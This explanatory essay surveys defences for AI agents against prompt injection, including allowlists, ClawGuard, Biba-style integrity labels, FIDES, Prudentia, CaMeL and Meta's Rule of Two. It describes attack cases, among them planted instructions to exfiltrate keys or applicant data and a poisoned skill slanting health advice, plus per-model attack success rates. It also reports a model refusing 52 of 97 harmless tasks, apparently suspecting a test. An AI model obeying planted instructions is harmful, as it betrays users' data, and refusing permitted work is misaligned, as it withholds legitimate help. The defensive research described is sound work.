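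Blocklists can also reduce contact with ordinary malicious sites. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran nearly 56,000 queries through six AI search tools, Google and Bing. At least two security vendors had flagged 439 of the domains in the results, or about 0.36%. Blocking the 44 flagged domains that appeared most often would have removed about 59% of all flagged domains' appearances. The count covers only sites that vendors had already caught, and the vendors were looking for threats such as malware, not false claims about timber.

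A reputation ranking lowers a doubtful page in the results without removing it, so the assistant can still reach the sawmill. But ranking by popularity also pushes down many of the sites that AI search adds. Zhang and colleagues found that 37% of domains appeared only in the AI tools' results. Copilot's median site ranked 3,912th in Tranco, compared with 746th for ordinary Google results. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) similarly found that Gemini drew on more sites outside the top 10,000 than ordinary Google search or AI Overviews did.

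Editorial ratings can have odd effects when software applies them mechanically. Zhang and colleagues converted the factual-accuracy ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, an American rating site, to a scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia, which supplied nearly a third of all the rated results, scored −0.9, so a rule that refused everything below zero would have excluded it.

A ranking can also promote a better page only if one exists, so in a data void the planted page may come first whatever its score. Liu and colleagues suggest capping the share of an answer that any one domain can supply and giving less weight to very recent user posts. They did not test either measure, and the second would be a problem for questions about today's news.

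### Asking the user

Another compromise is to let the assistant open an unlisted site if the user agrees. OpenAI argues that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking, a problem Vardanyan calls "permission overload".

At the rates found in the citation studies, a user would see about 38 warnings for one question if the assistant opened 50 pages, each on a different site, and the list contained the 25 most-cited domains. Even with a list of a million sites, the user would see between seven and twelve. Remembering past approvals would reduce the number, but a research task keeps turning up new sites.

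The user is often no better placed to decide than the software. A warning about the genuine sawmill looks the same as a warning about an attacker's imitation, and the buyer has heard of neither. Asking the user makes more sense when it is rare and the user knows something the system does not, such as whether a colleague really sent a link. OpenAI's exact-address check makes such questions rarer, but it does not assess whether a page is reliable.

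### A list written for each task

*CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security layer for AI agents. Before the work starts, the layer asks the user to approve a whole list of the sites, files and commands that the task should need. The agent's own model drafts the list from the user's request before opening any outside page, so planted text cannot influence the draft. The user can correct the list before confirming it.

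From then on, software outside the model checks every action. It blocks anything on a blocklist, permits anything on the allowlist and prompts the user about the rest. The operator can add fixed rules, such as a ban on reading stored passwords, which a task's list cannot override.

In the researchers' example, a user asks for a summary of three posts on a named site, so the allowlist contains that site and the folder for the summary. One post includes an instruction to send a private key to an attacker. The model tries to do so, but the software blocks the command, and the agent then saves the summary. The list limited the damage but did not keep the planted text from reaching the model, because the text was on an approved site.

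Zhao and colleagues tested five models on three collections of attacks hidden in web pages and local files, with every request for approval refused. Without any added defence, 92.78% to 100% of the attacks failed, which left little room for improvement. With ClawGuard, 99.08% to 100% failed. ClawGuard made more difference against attacks hidden in tool descriptions, raising the average share that failed from 62.1% to 89.5% in one collection.

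Some of the remaining failures came from "skills", packages of instructions that people download to extend an agent. In one case, a false style guide made the agent favour natural remedies over medicines while it edited a health document. The agent contacted no forbidden site and ran no forbidden command, so no rule applied. A list written for the task fails to catch false or slanted content, just as a permanent list does.

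Agents' success rates fell moderately. On WebArena, a test with realistic websites, agents kept 78.5% of their usual success rate when the software refused every request for approval, and 91.7% when the user could approve up to three per task. Precise lists also depend on a capable model. Across web, operating-system and coding tasks without approvals, GPT-5.4 lost 8.1% of its usual success rate and DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 21.6%.

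WebArena uses a fixed set of sites, though, so it does not test a search for unknown ones. In the rubberwood search, the model cannot list sawmills it has not yet found. If its allowlist permits any site in the search results, an attacker only has to get a site into those results. If it does not, a person must approve each new site, and the warnings return. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how people cope with approvals over long periods. Their method fits best when the request makes clear which sites the task needs, but a person could also have written the list in those cases.

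### When a strict list is worth the loss

Based on his experience of running a browser agent, Vardanyan thinks developers should give up on general-purpose agents that act unsupervised and build specialised ones with strict domain lists. He considers even a 1% failure rate unacceptable for an agent with access to a user's bank, email and company systems. He founded a company that makes such an agent, and his evidence is practical experience and public incidents, without a controlled comparison of the two designs.

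The case for a strict list depends on whether a missing page or a bad page does more harm. If the hospital's medicines assistant finds no approved page about a dose, a nurse has to phone a pharmacist, which takes a few minutes. A wrong dose from an unknown site could injure a patient. For the rubberwood search, a missing page does more harm, because the company could miss its best supplier, while the buyer will check any candidate before signing a contract.

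A strict list also needs a rule for questions that no listed source can answer. In tests of AI search tools by Zhang and colleagues, 82% of Grok's responses and 38% of Gemini's cited no website, perhaps because the models relied more on what they had learned in training. If the hospital's assistant answered this way when no listed source had the answer, it could give a dose from an unapproved source. The software should therefore withhold any dose it cannot support with a passage from an approved source and refer the nurse to a pharmacist.

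## Limiting what a system may do after it has read an untrusted source

A buyer looking for a new rubberwood supplier needs an assistant that can read sites nobody has approved. The software around the assistant can let it read them, record that it has done so in integrity labels attached to the data, and block certain actions afterwards. For example, the assistant could still compare sawmills but no longer pay one.

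### Biba's low-water mark

Kenneth Biba set out the idea in 1977 for military computers that many people shared. Security rules at the time concentrated on keeping data secret, but Biba wanted to protect important data from corruption. One of his examples was a database of transport routes. Many programs could safely read it, but a bad change could ruin military logistics in an emergency.

Biba gave an integrity level *i* to each running program *s* and to each file or other store of data *o*. A higher level means more trust. Under his low-water-mark rule, a program that reads *o* gets the new level

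$$i'(s) = \min\big(i(s),\, i(o)\big)$$

The program may then change an object only if $i(o) \le i(s)$, meaning the object is no more trusted than the program, and it may start another program only if that program's level is no higher than its own. A program is treated as no more trustworthy than the least trusted thing it has read. Biba proved that these rules prevent information in a low-level file from ever reaching a higher-level one, however many programs pass it along.

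Suppose an assistant starts at level 2 and reads a web page at level 1. The assistant drops to level 1 and can no longer change payment records, which are at level 2. This happens whether or not the page contains an instruction, so the protection does not depend on detecting one.

Biba also described the main drawback, which is that a program's level never rises again. The program can therefore lose the ability to change files it needs to change, and the only remedy is to restart it.

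### Labels and checks in FIDES

Microsoft researchers adapted this approach to AI agents in FIDES, a system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). Every piece of data in FIDES has a label with two parts. The integrity part is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality part can list the people who may read the data. Ordinary software attaches the label when a tool returns the data, without using the model. It can label fields separately, so an email's verified sender address can be labelled trusted and its text untrusted.

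When the system derives new data *z* from *x* and *y*, it combines their labels:

$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$$

The symbol ⊔ means that the result takes the stricter label. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data, which is Biba's minimum in another notation. For confidentiality, only people allowed to read both sources may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

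FIDES also labels the model's context, meaning everything the model has received so far in the task. Nobody can reliably tell which part of the context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the label of the whole context.

The software checks these labels before each tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe Prudentia, the successor to FIDES, and state the two main rules:

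- **Trusted action:** the assistant may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if it chose that action in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow:** the assistant may send data only to people who may read it.

A tool call that sends data out must satisfy at least one of these rules. If the context is trusted, the software treats the call as one the user wanted. Harmless calls, such as reading a calendar, are always allowed.

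### A calendar and an unknown web page

Suppose the furniture company's buyer asks the assistant to reserve an unloading slot, look up a sawmill's loading hours and tell the warehouse manager. The company trusts the warehouse calendar's entries because it has blocked outside invitations, so only employees can write to the calendar. Nobody has assessed the sawmill's website. In this simple version, the model sees everything the tools return.

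| Proposed action | Context label at that moment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the warehouse calendar | Trusted, anyone may read | Allowed |
| Reserve Thursday at 10:00 | Trusted, staff only | Allowed, because the context is trusted |
| Open the sawmill's page | Trusted, staff only | Allowed, because the context is trusted |
| Send the loading hours to the warehouse manager | Untrusted, staff only | Allowed, because the manager is on the staff |
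| Email the delivery schedule to an address on the page | Untrusted, staff only | Refused |

The last action breaks both rules, because the assistant chose it after reading untrusted text and the owner of the address is not allowed to read staff data. The software would also block the assistant from moving the calendar slot at this point, since that is a consequential action in an untrusted context.

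After reading an untrusted page, the system would even refuse to open a second unknown page, because that page's address could carry calendar details to the site's owner. The same refusals would follow whether the first page came from an honest sawmill or a malicious site.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

FIDES avoids many of these refusals by hiding untrusted results from the model that plans the work. The software stores the sawmill's page in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading the page, so the context stays trusted.

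If the planning model needs information from the page, it can query an isolated model that has no tools, much as Untrusted Content Masking does with reviews. FIDES also records how much information an answer's format can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries a single bit, so a policy might let an action depend on one from an untrusted page but not on free text. Costa and colleagues left these restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need them.

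The labels on individual arguments allow finer rules. A company can require an email's recipient to come from a trusted source while letting the body come from the web. It can also require a payment's account number to come from a trusted source, so a number that an outsider planted on a web page would fail the check even if it looked like a real one.

FIDES only prevents direct copying of confidential data. An attacker who can see which tools the assistant calls, and in what order, may still learn something from its choices. ZombieAgent leaked data from ChatGPT in a similar way, through its choice of which ready-made address to open. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean banning almost every outgoing call after the assistant has read anything confidential.

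Prudentia keeps the same checks but gives the planning model the labels and rules, so that it can look for a plan that satisfies them. Before opening a variable, the model must give a reason for needing the contents and list the tools it will call next. It can also prompt the user to endorse the contents, which changes their label to trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

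### CaMeL and its fixed plan

CaMeL, another design from 2025, has the planning model write the whole task as a short program before any tool returns data. A separate model without tools processes the untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against security policies before each tool call. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the program runs, but it cannot add a step that the program does not contain. In FIDES, by contrast, the planning model may open a variable halfway through a task and change its plan, but its context then becomes untrusted. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used test of prompt injection.

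A fixed plan is awkward when the agent can't know in advance what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots by having the planner write loops and branches for the situations it expects. In *ActGov*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that such plans are too rigid for long tasks, and they instead check each action against rules verified beforehand. But ActGov relies on a language model to supply some of the facts these rules use, including whether a value came from an untrusted source. If planted text misleads that model, ActGov will apply its rules to false information.

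### When one agent instructs another

Labels protect a system only if they stay attached to the data at every handover. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection but no added data policies. The user asked a coordinating agent to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

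The coordinator and the database agent kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as its user's words and emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with two separate channels between agents, one for instructions and one for data. The software keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. The same mistake could occur in an assistant's long-term memory if the assistant saves a note from an unknown page without its label, because a later session may treat the note as trusted.

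### Task success and cost

Earlier studies made label-based designs look expensive because they compared an agent that got no human help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. In practice, many products ask a person to approve each consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measured how many tasks an agent completes with a limited number of approvals:

$$\mathrm{TCR@}k = \frac{\text{tasks completed with at most } k \text{ approvals each}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

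They used AgentDojo, which contains 97 tasks and 629 security tests (*AgentDojo*, 2024). The tasks cover office work, banking, Slack and travel. The figures below are for GPT-5, averaged over five runs without attacks.

| Design | Completed with no approvals | Completed with unlimited approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, with approval of every consequential action | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
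| Labels and checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

With Prudentia, the user would have had to approve something about once every eleven completed tasks, compared with three times every four without labels. The benefit depends on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approvals, while FIDES completed 50.3%.

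Prudentia also uses more computing than labels and checks alone. With GPT-4o, its average cost ranged from 3.9 to 6.3 US cents across the four groups of tasks, about four to ten times as much. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce this cost. A few cents matter little for a single order, but they add up for a service that handles millions of requests.

The researchers did not measure security in these AgentDojo runs. They argue that no attack can succeed, because the software stops every forbidden action and a person then rejects the harmful ones. In the earlier tests of FIDES with attacks, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 succeeded when text was hidden in variables but tool calls were not checked, and none succeeded with the checks on.

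Success rates under attack are harder to interpret. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that some of AgentDojo's planted texts overwrite information the agent needs, such as the contents of a bill, so even a perfectly protected agent would fail the task.

Kolluri and colleagues also tested Prudentia on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites from the WASP benchmark. Attacks diverted unprotected agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. It completed more tasks than the unprotected agent in seven of the eight combinations of site and model, and the same number in the eighth. The tasks suited Prudentia, though, because the agent only had to leave a comment or upvote a post, which it could do without reading what strangers had written.

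CaMeL also seems to reduce task success less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models 112 professional tasks, in a system where a coordinating agent can delegate work to four specialised ones. Protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two.

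### How often recent models follow planted instructions

The more often a model obeys planted text, the more these limits have to prevent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues published results for a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share each task. They ran 949 combinations of task and attack on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | Harmless tasks completed without CaMeL |
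|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% |

With separate channels for instructions and data, no attack succeeded on any model. The low attack success rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is probably due to its limited ability, since a model that fails most of its users' tasks will also fail many of the tasks attackers set it.

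The results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are a large improvement on the older models, but the attacks date from a public benchmark released in 2024. *AgentDojo* itself describes its attacks as relatively simple. Fable 5 may even have recognised the test. It refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that it associated the setting with attacks. (Some of those refusals must have been partial or from runs with CaMeL, because the model completed 69.1% of the tasks without it.)

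Real attackers can keep changing their text until an attack works. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study of such adaptive attacks in which some succeeded against each frontier model tested.

Even a 1.5% attack success rate is high for an agent that faces many attacks. If each of 50 attempts had an independent 1.5% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 53%.

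A model that resists malicious instructions in the sources it reads will less often need limits on its actions to prevent harm, but an agent with access to payments or private files still needs those limits.

### Simpler limits: the Rule of Two and Agent Origin Sets

A company can apply the same idea without labelling every piece of data. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, says that an agent should have at most two of these three properties within one session:

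- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should work under human supervision. The refused email in the calendar example required all three, because the assistant had read an unknown page and a private calendar and was about to contact an outsider.

A developer can follow the rule by removing a tool, which is much less work than building FIDES. But an agent with only two of the properties can still cause some kinds of harm. For example, an agent that reads strangers' reviews and places orders could buy the wrong product without seeing any private data. The rule also treats a session that has read one untrusted page the same as one that has read a thousand.

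Google's Agent Origin Sets, announced for Chrome's built-in agent in December 2025, restrict which websites the agent can use for each task and what it can do there. An origin is roughly a website as the browser identifies it. On some origins the agent may only read, while on others it may also click and type. A separate component, which does not see untrusted page content, decides whether a new origin is relevant to the task.

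This lets an agent read a site without being able to act on it, which an ordinary domain filter does not. If Comet had worked this way, an agent summarising a Reddit page should have had no access to the user's Gmail. But if the user asks the agent to reply on Reddit, it needs permission to type there, and a planted comment could still influence what it posts.

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service employee who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the employee, so the employer's software caps refunds and flags suspicious emails. For the same reason, small applications that ChatGPT builds run in a restricted environment that prompts the user for consent if it detects unexpected communication.

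### Labels still need someone to judge the source

FIDES enforces labels but doesn't check whether they are correct. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that every field attacked in the test was already labelled untrusted. A company has to assign labels before it knows where an attack will come from, perhaps using its tiers of approved sources.

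Some decisions about which data to label as trusted are difficult. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password, which the software allowed because amounts and dates were labelled as trusted. But the sender of a payment chooses its amount, so an outsider could influence whether the agent changed the password.

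A trusted label can also become wrong later. If an attacker breaks into the timber supplier's approved site and changes the account number, the new number inherits the site's trusted label and passes the payment check. FIDES and Prudentia also rely on tools and their descriptions being trustworthy, so they do not protect against a tool server that changes its tool descriptions after approval.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might relabel an untrusted document as trusted if a classifier finds no injection in it. This would make more tasks possible, but they warn that the guarantee would be no stronger than the classifier.

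### Most of a long task ends up untrusted

The drawback that Biba described in 1977 is worse for assistants, because users often want them to act on what they read. In 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 42.9% of its Slack tasks, the right actions depend on what the tools return. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a bill and pay it. FIDES blocks many such tasks by design, because the file that names the payee is untrusted.

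A user can lift these restrictions by endorsing an email as trusted, but may not see instructions hidden in it in white text. Once the email is trusted, those instructions can influence every later action without another prompt to the user. Kolluri and colleagues say that approval screens should show the data's labels and origin, but leave their design to future work.

Splitting the work between two sessions helps in some cases. The buyer can search for sawmills in a session that has no access to payments or email, read its report, and then start a new session to contact the sawmill she has chosen. The new context contains only what she types. This restart is Biba's remedy, and it works if she checks the sawmill's details before copying them, because the software will treat them as her own words.

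### False answers that break no rule

An attacker can sometimes do harm through an action the policy allows. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks the assistant to send someone a summary of recent emails. If one of the emails contains an instruction to write an empty summary and the isolated model follows it, the planning model never sees the instruction, and the software correctly sends the empty summary to the person the user named. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but it would then block every summary of outside emails.

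In the calendar example, the assistant sent the sawmill's loading hours to the warehouse manager. If the page gave the wrong hours, the company's lorry would arrive when the sawmill was closed, even though the software had applied every rule correctly. The answer to the buyer may contain the same mistake. FIDES treats answers to the user as harmless and by default shows them without checking them.

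The software still tracks the label of the final answer, though, and could display it. Biba considered a similar variant, in which a program may write to a trusted file but lowers the file's level by doing so. He noted that this makes a bad change apparent but does not prevent it. A label beside the loading hours would show the buyer that they came from an unassessed page, but she would still have to phone the sawmill to find out whether they were right.
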